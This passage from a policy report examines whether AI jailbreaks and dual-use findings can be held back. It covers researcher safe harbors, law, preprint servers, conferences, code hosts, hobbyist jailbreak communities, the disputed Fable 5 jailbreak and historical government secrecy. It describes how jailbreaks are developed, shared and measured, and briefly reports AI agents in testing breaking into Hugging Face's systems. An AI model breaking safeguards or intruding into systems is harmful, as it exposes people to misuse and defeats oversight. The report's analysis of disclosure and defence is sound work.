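No single number of months describes these gaps, because an open model can match closed models on one test and fail another completely. Whatever the lag in a given field, controlling access only delays research until open models reach the level of today's closed ones. Researchers can then study that level without anyone's permission. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it, which is the reason Anthropic gives for Project Glasswing.

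Methods can get past access controls sooner than capabilities can. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a researcher can develop it on a downloaded model, where no filter or account ban interferes, and then publish it. Readers can then try it on a hosted model. That model's developer could not have stopped the experiment, though it could block the method after seeing the paper.

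Filters can also push defenders towards open models. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the code host Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but every one they tried refused because the records contained attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, and researchers who meet the same refusals can do the same.

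### The demand for a safe harbor

Many researchers want companies to give up some of this control. Longpre and colleagues published their paper with an open letter asking for a legal safe harbor and a technical one.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive the terms that forbid such tests. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had both reserved in their existing promises to security researchers.

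The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts, since a promise not to sue doesn't prevent a ban. Companies would try not to penalise good-faith testers. They would also explain suspensions, hear appeals and restore accounts closed by mistake. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities and non-profits, rather than the companies, could decide which researchers get access. Each institution would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to the institution and hold it responsible. Meta already shares some social media data with researchers through the University of Michigan in a similar way.

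One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, which others could examine afterwards. Someone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would get none. This works for lawsuits, which come after the conduct anyway. It is less helpful to a company that sees a stream of questions about nerve agents and has to decide immediately whether to close the account. Longpre and colleagues accept that some exemptions may need review in advance, and a university could help most in those cases by vouching for the researcher.

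A safe harbor would also bring more findings under a publication rule, because researchers would agree to coordinated disclosure in exchange for protection. A company that bans testing has no such agreement with the people who test anyway. Developers may therefore have more influence over what researchers publish if they permit testing.

Companies have only partly accommodated outside safety research. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) still complained a year later that developers often block safety research through restrictive terms or suspend people who report flaws. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of developers' openness, includes a question on whether they disclose their policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. Since Fable 5's return, Anthropic has invited researchers to report hacking-related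 jailbreaks of the model through the bounty platform HackerOne.

Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower safe harbor, which would protect auditors and safety researchers only if they followed established good practice. They want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable when a test does harm. Davidson and colleagues propose that companies add a standard "Research Use" section to their terms, modelled on academic licences for software and data. It would permit genuine research that had appropriate ethical oversight. An American ethics board could not review the student's chatbot study, so her university would need some other body to approve it.

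### What the law adds

Besides closing accounts, companies in the United States can sue people who access a computer without authorisation, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or who get round technical locks on copyrighted works, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. How either law applies to jailbreaks is uncertain. According to Longpre and colleagues, when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

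A pending appeal in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity could clarify the first law. Perplexity's software shops on Amazon with customers' passwords, although Amazon forbids it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that an agent acting for an account holder should count as authorised, but *Policy Pulse* reports that he considers the question unsettled. If a company's ban can make access with a valid login unauthorised, researchers who break a chatbot's terms will face greater legal risk.

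The Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research. Its policy does not bind companies, and a study of whether a chatbot gives advice on weapons may not count as security research. Companies' safe-harbor promises mostly deal with anti-hacking laws, and a company could still sue over trade secrets. These promises also cannot excuse a crime, and some tests of image generators produce pictures that are illegal to make for any purpose.

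Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from the copyright act's ban on breaking digital locks. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to investigate bias in generative AI, and the Office refused it in 2024. Petitions for the current round were due by 24 August 2026, and comments on renewing existing exemptions by 28 September. An exemption would remove one legal threat, but a company could still close a researcher's account.

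The British government wants to add a defence for security researchers to its computer-misuse law through a forthcoming National Security Bill. As reported in July 2026, the defence would cover only British citizens with a particular professional accreditation, about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals. They could scan systems connected to the internet, but would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming it or judging how serious it was. Jen Ellis, who campaigns for researchers' legal protection, warned that the plan would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The defence would also exclude the use of automated tools, so if a court decided that running a script of test questions against a chatbot was an offence, even an accredited researcher would not be protected.

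## Can preprint servers, conferences and code hosts hold a finding back?

Once the doctoral student has saved the chatbots' answers, no AI company can take them back. To get credit for the study, she will probably post a paper on arXiv, submit it to a conference and put her test scripts on GitHub or Hugging Face. People at each of these can reject her work, but they mostly look for bad research rather than dangerous research.

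### arXiv's moderators

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They see a paper before the public does and can decline it for careless writing, plagiarism, a lack of originality or a subject that arXiv does not cover. They can also decline one whose images would cause serious offence. The published rules do not mention biological weapons, dual-use research or working attacks. arXiv reserves the right to decline anything "in its sole discretion", so it could refuse a paper that contains a jailbreak, but no published rule tells a moderator to look for one.

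Moderators also have little time to check a paper. According to the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives by 2 p.m. Eastern time on a Tuesday normally becomes public at 8 p.m. the same day. The longest scheduled wait, over a weekend, is a little more than three days, although moderators can hold a paper for longer.

Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when staff and moderators also had to deal with almost 9,000 support tickets. She attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make papers faster to produce. On 1 October arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month, but it still received a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite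 author cap* (2026). Thomas Dietterich of arXiv's editorial advisory council says the number of weak papers delays good ones by days or weeks, as IT之家 reports in *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) ("Surge in AI-padded papers"). These delays affect harmless and dangerous papers alike, and the cap doesn't stop someone who has a single jailbreak to publish.

First-time authors also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Until January 2026, an e-mail address from a university or research institute was enough for a first submission. The endorser should know the person or see the paper, but does not have to read it closely. The student could ask her supervisor, but a hobbyist may not know anyone to ask. arXiv also typically turns away research by undergraduates and school pupils, according to its *Policies for specific content types*. These rules keep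 out people without connections, however harmless their work is. arXiv points out that anyone who fails to get an endorsement can still post the paper on their own website.

An author whose paper arXiv declines can appeal. In *Appealing a moderation decision*, arXiv asks for a detailed description of the research and reasons to reconsider, and rules out repeated requests that add nothing new. The decision on an appeal is final. In some cases arXiv requires that a conventional journal accept the paper first, which could take months.

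arXiv has much less control after it announces a paper. It treats the paper as part of the permanent record and considers a request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to license the work. It may withdraw a paper that breaks its rules, but the earlier versions normally remain available. By 12 March 2026 it had received 2,980,812 submissions and deleted 156, according to its *Monthly Submissions* page. That is about one in 19,000.

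arXiv could be stricter, as its campaign against careless AI-written papers shows. Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, now risk a year's suspension. CERN Courier (2026) reports that software helps to identify suspect papers and that the number held for review has risen even faster than the rejection rate. arXiv also requires authors of computer-science review articles to prove that a peer-reviewed outlet has accepted them, according to The Decoder. It could require the same of papers that contain a working jailbreak, or hold them until the developer has had 90 days to respond.

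Such a rule would be harder to apply than the existing ones. A moderator can recognise a review article by its form and a false reference by looking it up, but to judge a jailbreak they would need to know which models it works on, how much harm it makes possible and whether the developer has already blocked it.

### What the biology servers screen for

bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, do turn away papers because they are dangerous. Their founders explained the policy in The BMJ's *Pandemic preprints* (2021). They decline work that might threaten biosecurity, endanger individuals or undermine public health measures, and advise the authors to publish in a journal after peer review. Before COVID-19 they had declined work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They made an exception for the new virus because many laboratories needed the results quickly,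 but continued to screen those papers for dual-use risks. medRxiv is the stricter of the two, according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints.

The founders worried mainly that a preprint might be wrong. A false report that a vaccine is unsafe could lead to deaths, and expert review makes such a mistake less likely. Peer review does not protect against a jailbreak in the same way, because a jailbreak is dangerous when it works. A reviewer who confirms the method or helps clarify it makes the paper more useful to an attacker. Sending the paper to a journal would still delay it, which could help if the developer used the time to fix the flaw.

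The results of screening for danger also depend heavily on who or what does it. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms. The search found 2,361 papers. The researchers gave the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 signs of dual-use risk. It gave 232 papers an average score of at least 3 on one or more signs.

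bioRxiv was not necessarily wrong to post all 232 papers. GPT-4.1 scored the papers without their methods sections, and no large group of human experts checked its scores. One paper it flagged studied how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which public health officials need to know. Sharma and colleagues also ran the same 1,000 papers through a second model, which gave an average score of 0.19 across all the signs, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. A server that relied on such software could therefore hold back many papers or very few, depending on which model it used.

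If the other papers from the keyword search were similar, GPT-4.1 would flag about 1% of all bioRxiv papers. At the same rate, it would have flagged more than 400 arXiv papers in October 2026, and someone qualified would have had to read each one. The real rate for AI papers could be very different. The biological criteria would not find jailbreaks, because they cover matters such as how a pathogen spreads. Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random arXiv papers as a control, and the average score was almost zero.

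If one server declines a paper, its authors can also submit it to another. Two Oxford researchers have proposed that once any major server flags a paper as potentially dangerous, the others should refuse it until it has passed peer review. They point out in Laboratory Equipment's *Biosecurity in the Age of Open Science* that only a few servers would need to agree. According to a forum post, *Biosecurity dual use filtering project proposal*, bioRxiv and medRxiv co-founder Richard Sever has said that this kind of screening "already happens to an extent" and that his servers and arXiv communicate regularly.

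This would work best for biologists, who usually try bioRxiv first. Most AI researchers go directly to arXiv, so the other servers would have no flags to act on unless arXiv started flagging papers.

### Ethics review at the AI conferences

Conference reviewers traditionally judge a paper on its scientific merit. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work, which it replaced with a checklist the following year. A NeurIPS reviewer who sees an ethical problem can refer the paper to separate ethics reviewers. They advise the programme chairs, who are the senior researchers running the selection and who make the final decision. In 2020 the chairs rejected only a handful of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. ICML and ICLR also let reviewers raise ethical concerns.

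Shevlane devotes a chapter of his study to these new rules. The difficulties he examines include the incentive to avoid controversial topics in impact statements and the gap between a piece of research and its eventual applications. An author who describes a serious misuse gives reviewers a reason to object. The gap is large for a new training method, which people may use for thousands of purposes, but much smaller for a jailbreak, because the method in the paper is already the attack. Reviewers should therefore find jailbreaks easier to judge than most AI research, if someone refers the paper to them.

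Instead of rejecting a paper, conference chairs can accept it on condition that the authors remove something. But the only thing the chairs can withhold is a place at the conference. That place matters to a doctoral student because, as Shevlane notes, employers often ask applicants for papers at these conferences. It matters much less to an established firm, and not at all to a hobbyist who never submits.

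Conferences have even less power over a finding that is already online when they review it. Suppose the student posts her paper on arXiv on 1 May, with the prompts in an appendix, and sends it to a conference two weeks later. In August the ethics reviewers ask her to take the prompts out. She posts a new version without them, but arXiv keeps the old one, and anyone interested has already had three months to copy it. If the conference had rejected the paper, she could have submitted it to another, and the prompts would still be online.

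ICLR itself posts submissions on a public website, without the authors' names, while reviewers are still assessing them, and rejected papers generally stay there. Attackers can therefore already read a paper when an ICLR ethics reviewer is assessing it.

Conferences could get more control by refusing papers whose authors had already posted dangerous details. Authors could still post their results at once, but would show the method only to reviewers. A ban on all early preprints would be unpopular because authors would risk losing credit for being first. SecureBio and MLCommons have already done by choice what the narrower rule would require.

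### Rules that ask for care and rules that ask for code

Organisers of security conferences, such as the IEEE symposium, have more experience with working attacks, and they expect authors to warn the owner of a vulnerable system well before publication. But security and AI researchers also want authors to publish their code. Shevlane compares a researcher's code to a biologist's laboratory notebook, because others need it to repeat the experiment. He writes that AI researchers are expected to release a paper's software promptly, and that AI systems therefore spread with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific results rather than hazardous machines.

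Authors submitting to NeurIPS report on the same checklist whether they have released their code and data and what safeguards they have put in place if a release carries a high risk of misuse. They may withhold code if they explain why, unless it is central to the paper's contribution, as with a new open benchmark. USENIX Security, another leading security conference, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work and expects them either to share their materials or to justify not doing so.

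Because of these exceptions, the rules do not force anyone to publish an attack script. But an author who holds something back has to explain why, and a reviewer may give a lower mark to a result that nobody can reproduce. The conflict is sharpest for benchmarks. A conference that insisted on full release, as JailbreakBench does, would have to turn away a test like the Virology Capabilities Test.

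Conferences could ease the conflict by asking a few trusted reviewers to run the withheld code and report whether it works. The DNA-screening team has a similar arrangement with IBBIS, except that access continues after publication. A conference committee usually disbands within a year, so another body would have to look after the files.

### GitHub and Hugging Face

Nobody at GitHub reads a program before it becomes public. Anyone with an account can publish one in seconds, and the company normally acts only after a complaint.

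In March 2021, the security researcher Nguyen Jang posted code on GitHub that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used e-mail server. Microsoft had released a patch, but many organisations had not installed it and hackers were breaking into their systems. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours, saying it broke the site's rules because attackers were exploiting the flaw. Some security researchers accused GitHub of protecting its parent company, and working versions of the attack were available elsewhere within days.

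GitHub rewrote its policy that June to explicitly allow research into vulnerabilities, malicious software and exploits, even when attackers could use the results. It can still restrict material that directly supports an ongoing attack, and the owner can appeal. Under this policy, a script that automates a jailbreak would normally stay online if its author published it for research. GitHub is therefore even less of a barrier than arXiv, where moderators see a paper before it is posted.

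Hugging Face lets the owner of a model or data set restrict downloads to users who log in, share their contact details and accept any conditions the owner sets. The owner can approve requests automatically or review each one. This suits a researcher who wants to keep attack data from casual readers, but an e-mail address is weak proof of identity, and an approved user can pass the files on.

Hugging Face can also disable a model. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, released GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously offensive message board. Hugging Face first restricted access and then blocked downloads, but copies remained available on other sites, as did copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

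Hosts have the most influence over large files. A leading open-weight model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and few people can distribute that much data to the public without a host. But a jailbreak may be a paragraph of text, which its author can paste anywhere.

### What money or law could change

Of these outlets, arXiv has the best chance of delaying an academic's finding, because its moderators act before publication and AI researchers want their papers there. It would need a rule, people qualified to apply it and money to pay for the work. arXiv left Cornell University on 1 July 2026 to become an independent non-profit, and it depends on donors such as the Simons Foundation and on contributions from member institutions. These donors and members could pay for a small team to examine papers that report working attacks, or make such checks a condition of their support. Research funders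 could also require their grant holders to notify the developer before posting a jailbreak anywhere.

A law would be most effective for data that hosts have not yet released. More than 100 researchers have endorsed access rules for new pathogen data, according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). One of them, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, said that legitimate researchers should have access but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet". A legal duty to check who downloads such data would make Hugging Face's optional gate an effective control, because a new data set has no copies in circulation and is expensive to recreate. The same duty would do little to prevent the publication of a jailbreak, since an author refused by every host in one country could still post it on a personal website or a server abroad.

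## Can hobbyist jailbreak communities be controlled?

A hobbyist can publish a new jailbreak without arXiv or a conference, since it may be short enough to fit in a forum post. Many people post, test and collect jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord, X and prompt-sharing websites, and most of them have no employer or university that could object. Platforms can still close the places where hobbyists meet, AI companies can block the jailbreaks, and hobbyists can keep their findings to themselves.

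### Who takes part and how they earn standing

Reddit is made up of forums called subreddits, which anyone can normally read. Discord is made up of servers, which are groups of chat rooms that people join through an invitation link. On prompt-sharing websites such as FlowGPT, users upload labelled prompts for others to copy. On X, a well-known person can announce a jailbreak directly to followers and journalists.

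People also take part for different reasons. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, jailbreaking in 2022 mostly meant getting ChatGPT to tell a joke it was supposed to refuse. Some want material that a company's rules forbid, while others want to learn a model's limits. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece that sides with the hobbyists, also cites the frustration of paying customers who think companies have tightened restrictions without delivering promised options such as an adult mode.

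Members earn standing by showing that a jailbreak works. On JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks until May 2023, users voted on how effective each one was against ChatGPT. Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous tester who broke OpenAI's open-weight models within hours in August 2025, is known for his speed. His group, BT6, calls him "infamous for breaking every frontier model within hours of release" in *Frontier AI Red Team*. This is advertising, but it shows what the group expects people to admire. Coordinated disclosure would hurt a reputation like his, because nobody would be impressed by his speed if he waited 90 days to publish.

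Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) describes BT6 as a collective of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency" and says that Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic. The producers disguised his voice and his colleague John V.'s. Because Pliny works under a pseudonym, a company that dislikes his posts cannot easily sue him or complain to an employer. A bounty that requires silence also has little appeal for someone who wants to publish.

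### A year of shared prompts

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that these communities shared between December 2022 and December 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. They identified the jailbreaks mostly by the labels that users had given the prompts. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

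| Type of source | Number of sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 subreddits | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 servers | 1,106 | 469 |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 websites | 12,763 | 509 |
| Public datasets | 2 datasets | 216 | 2 |

Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They produced nine each on average, and together nearly a fifth of the total. One person can have several accounts, so the number of dedicated people may have been smaller.

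Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similar prompts identified by software, not groups of people. A group can spread across several platforms as users copy and alter a prompt.

The main places for sharing jailbreaks changed during the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks in each period measured, and sometimes all of them. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. One website, FlowGPT, supplied 405 of the year's jailbreaks, and its security team began an investigation after Shen and colleagues contacted it. Hobbyists had therefore moved in large numbers two years before Reddit closed their main forum there, so some of the movement after a ban might have happened without it.

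Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks on six language models, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted. Five jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. However, the models complied most often with questions about political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography. The study's high success rates show that OpenAI's rules were easy to break, but they are much weaker evidence that a hobbyist's prompt could help someone make a weapon.

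The study also covers only the most visible part of the hobby. To find Discord servers, Shen and colleagues searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 largest results and chose the six with channels for sharing prompts. This could not find unlisted servers or private messages. The only data from X, then called Twitter, was in a small dataset of prompts copied from images posted there and on Reddit. The study would also have missed people who keep their best jailbreaks secret so that companies don't fix them. It probably undercounts the most skilled people, who have the most to lose when a company sees their work.

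Public channels may miss many jailbreaks. 0DIN, an AI flaw-reporting programme, says in *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it already had 11 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Fable 5 when Pliny's claim about the model attracted attention in June 2026. 0DIN promotes its own testing software in the same article, so it has a reason to emphasise what others overlooked.

### Reddit closes a forum

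In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had grown from 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it to more than 229,000. Users said they had received no warning. According to PiunikaWeb, a notice on the page said only that the community had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Some users guessed that their prompts had threatened Reddit's deals to supply data to companies such as OpenAI, but they offered no proof.

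A replacement quickly appeared on 20 December, when someone registered a web address for a new ChatGPTJailbreak community. It runs on Lemmy, free software that anyone can use to host a forum similar to Reddit. URLert, a service that assesses websites, rated its traffic as low and placed it about 1.8 millionth in a ranking of popular sites. The registration shows that opening a new forum is easy, but the low traffic suggests that most of the old members did not follow.

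Where the others went is unclear. PiunikaWeb reported that they were filling up Discord servers and moving prompts to decentralised platforms. RoboRhythms argues that the ban merely pushed the same activity out of sight, where nobody could challenge reckless behaviour. Neither gives any data. Both accounts are plausible, but people who opposed the ban would probably say the same things even if activity had fallen.

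The 2023 data suggest that a ban would affect readers more than posters. Shen and colleagues collected 225 jailbreaks from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, about 16% of their total, all posted by 183 accounts, or little more than 1% of the subreddit's members at the time. Someone who has spent months refining jailbreaks will probably look for a new forum, but a curious person who saw them only because Reddit displayed them may not.

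Losing those readers could still reduce misuse, because a large public forum with ready-made prompts lets complete beginners use jailbreaks. Closing the forum makes such prompts harder to find by chance, but it hinders determined attackers much less, since they need to find only one working copy.

Copies of old jailbreak prompts are easy to find. Shen and colleagues put their data online for other researchers, including prompts taken from r/ChatGPTJailbreak up to November 2023, and Reddit's ban on the forum did not remove that collection. Many of those prompts no longer work on current commercial models, but prompts in a newer collection would stop working only after developers had responded to them.

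### What the bans on hateful subreddits can tell us

Reddit has closed forums on a much larger scale before. In June 2020 it began removing communities that engaged in hate speech and harassment. The Verge's *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content* describes the company's first results, which were nearly 7,000 subreddits banned and an 18% drop in the number of users posting hateful content.

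This is some evidence that bans can change behaviour on the platform that imposes them. However, the figure comes from Reddit and covers only Reddit, so a person who moved their abuse to another site would count towards the reduction. The company also banned thousands of communities, including some that had returned after an earlier ban, so the result does not show what closing a single forum achieves.

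A fall in jailbreak posts on Reddit would also be weaker evidence of a benefit than a similar fall in abuse. Abuse on Reddit hurts people who use Reddit, so reducing it protects them even if the abusers carry on elsewhere. A jailbreak posted on Reddit does not harm Reddit users in particular, and it works just as well if an attacker finds it on Discord.

A better test of the December ban would track the accounts that had posted in r/ChatGPTJailbreak and count the jailbreaks they posted on Reddit and elsewhere before and after it. It would also need a comparison with forums that stayed open, since a new model or filter can change activity everywhere. Discord's private servers would make the count incomplete. AI companies could fill part of the gap by checking their logs to see whether fewer people tried known jailbreaks in the weeks after the ban.

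### The terms of X

X changed its rules at about the same time. According to PiunikaWeb, X's terms of service from 15 January 2026 forbid "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls, and X can close the accounts of people who break them. Pliny was among the first to point out the change.

PiunikaWeb said the two events looked like part of a coordinated effort by major platforms, but its evidence is mainly the timing. X has its own reasons for such a clause, since it offers users the chatbot Grok and the new terms let it use their prompts and Grok's answers for training.

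A rule like this most naturally covers people who attack Grok through X. It less clearly covers someone who jailbreaks another company's model and posts a screenshot of the answer. X could interpret the clause broadly, and the threat of losing a large following might make some people more careful. But five months after the terms took effect, Pliny still used X to announce his claims about Fable 5.

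### Pliny's claims about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Pliny soon announced on X that he had "liberated" the model and obtained useful information on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. He posted screenshots and what he said was Fable 5's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a user's first question.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a spokesperson distinguished the model's own refusals, which users have long been able to talk models out of, from the separate filters that guard against the most dangerous requests. The company said a true jailbreak must get past those filters and provide real help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said a wider review of recent use had found no sign that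 anyone had done so.

Anthropic found that some of the answers Pliny posted did not come from Fable 5. The model's fallback system passes risky requests to the older Opus 4.8, which may have written those answers. If so, the filter worked as intended, and Pliny showed only what the weaker model would say. Anthropic also did not confirm that the system prompt was genuine, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

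The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. If it means getting a model to say something it was trained to refuse, Pliny may well have succeeded. Under Anthropic's narrower definition, he had to show that the answers were dangerous, and his public evidence did not establish that. The severity scale Anthropic proposed later that month would give the lowest rating to a jailbreak that added nothing to publicly available information. But the company was judging a failure of its own product, using logs that outsiders could not see.

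Anthropic's denial did not convince everyone. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote, without qualification, that Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" (Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*). An outside tester with access to both the screenshots and Anthropic's records could have determined which model produced each answer and whether any of them would help an attacker. Without such a check, Pliny's claim remains unverified.

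His way of publishing made this harder. Screenshots can attract attention on X, but readers cannot tell from them which model answered or what the poster left out. A university group that made the same claim in a paper would have to describe its tests, and reviewers could ask for the records. Hobbyists don't have to meet these requirements, so the public gets less reliable information.

### When a hobbyist has a reason to keep quiet

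Public jailbreaks can now have consequences that hobbyists dislike. Three days after Fable 5's release, an order from the American government led Anthropic to shut off the model for everyone. The fuller accounts trace the order to Amazon researchers' report of what Anthropic called a narrow bypass, but 0DIN blames Pliny's viral post. Anyone who believed 0DIN would have concluded that one post on X could take a leading model away from all its users. Willison (2026) wrote during the shutdown that non-technical decision-makers seemed ready to ban any model that could help programmers secure their code.

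A tester who wants people to have powerful models with few restrictions therefore has a reason to withhold a universal jailbreak, because publishing it could get the model banned. This reason applies even to testers who answer to no ethics board, have signed no contract and don't worry about attackers. It would be strongest for the jailbreaks that unlock the most, because those are most likely to alarm a government.

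It is still a poor substitute for coordinated disclosure. A hobbyist who keeps a jailbreak secret from the public may also keep it from the developer, and then nobody fixes the flaw. The hobbyist can keep using the jailbreak and share it with friends. If 28 people knew it and each independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 43%. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier example of 100 research groups, and members who trust one another might be less likely to leak.

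Outsiders also cannot tell whether a withheld jailbreak exists. Anyone can announce one to get attention, and a false claim looks the same as a true one. The cryptographic hash that the Partnership on AI suggested would prove that a text existed on a certain date, but not that it worked. It would be better for the hobbyist to show the jailbreak to an independent tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could confirm that it works without publishing the method. Many hobbyists would be reluctant, since the institute works with the developers and would presumably want them to fix the flaw.

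Fear of a ban does not reliably stop people from publishing jailbreaks, and it can even encourage them. Someone who wanted a model taken off the market would have a reason to publish the strongest jailbreak they could find. A person who kept quiet to protect one model might also post the method once the developer had replaced that model, even if the method still worked on others.

### Blocking the prompt instead of the post

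AI companies can make a published jailbreak useless without removing copies of it. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks they had collected succeeded less than 10% of the time. They inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard. The update affected prompts on both Reddit and FlowGPT, and would have affected the same prompts in private chats that moderators couldn't see.

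After the repair, the most effective jailbreaks still succeeded 48% of the time, and altered versions up to 86% of the time. A community that shares and modifies prompts is well suited to finding such versions, and the 28 persistent accounts had kept refining their prompts for months.

Later models seem harder to jailbreak. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because the government's order cut the tests short, and 0DIN was testing the models against attacks it already knew. In July, FAR.AI tried to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and failed, which fits the trend. As safeguards improve, casual members can contribute less, and the few people who can still defeat the safeguards matter more.

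The case for closing public forums is weaker because a company's staff can read an open subreddit as easily as an attacker can, and can use the posts to improve their filters. RoboRhythms makes this point when it calls the banned forum an informal stress test. The benefit is smaller for models on a company's own servers, because the company can also look for new jailbreaks in its logs, which show attempts even when the discussion is private. Anthropic searched its logs this way after Pliny's post.

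A public forum is more useful to the developer of an open-weight model, who has no logs of how people use their own copies. Posts there can show the developer that people have defeated the model's safeguards, in time to strengthen the next release.

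## Have governments ever kept academic research from being published?

Since the 1970s American officials have tried several times to stop people outside the government from publishing research, and unlike a platform, a government can threaten an author with prison. Officials put secrecy orders on two inventions for protecting messages, then lifted both after protests. A court stopped a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, until a newspaper printed similar information. The arrangement that lasted longest was voluntary for researchers.

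### What American law allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts presume that a prior restraint (an order forbidding speech before it occurs) is unconstitutional, so the government needs an exceptionally strong reason to get one. This protection applies regardless of who employs or pays the speaker, so hobbyists have it as much as professors do. However, a few laws let officials keep certain information secret.

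The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and revised in 1954, goes furthest. It covers information on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material, and on using that material to generate energy. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that such "restricted data" is secret from the moment it is created, even by a private individual. People often call it "born classified". A physicist with no grant and no security clearance could in principle break the law by circulating her own idea for a bomb. The Act doesn't cover jailbreaks themselves, but publishing a transcript might be illegal if the chatbot's answers included a nuclear weapon design.

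Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency or the Secretary of Energy believes that disclosing it would harm national security. This applies whether or not the government paid for the work. An order lasts a year, and officials can extend it. In cryptography, the science of codes, most orders came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Its director told Congress in 1980 that the agency had sponsored 260 orders over the years and had rescinded 62 in a single year. The Patent Office can't use the Act against someone who posts a jailbreak online and never applies for a patent.

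Export laws can reach further because they depend on what the information is about. In the 1980s, officials could treat sharing certain technical data with a foreigner as an export, even at an open scientific meeting in the United States. An unfunded researcher could therefore need a licence to give a talk if its subject was closely enough related to equipment on the government's control lists.

President Reagan tried to settle the resulting disputes with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). In it, the White House (1985) set the policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An agency that wanted to control such research had to classify it, and was supposed to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

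The directive had a large gap because it allowed restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. statutes", and those statutes included the export laws that had caused the argument. Later administrations still kept the policy. As national security adviser, Rice (2001) confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that it would stay in effect during a review of export controls. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a later Defense Department memo restated the policy.

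| Rule | What it does | Does it reach an unfunded researcher without a clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Makes nuclear-weapons information secret from its creation | Yes, but only on nuclear subjects |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Lets officials seal a patent application and forbid disclosure | Yes, if the researcher applies for a patent |
| Export laws, as officials applied them in the 1980s | Require a licence before foreigners receive certain technical data | Yes, if the data relate to a controlled item |
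| NSDD-189 | Tells agencies to classify research they fund or leave it open | No, since it limits what agencies do with research they fund |

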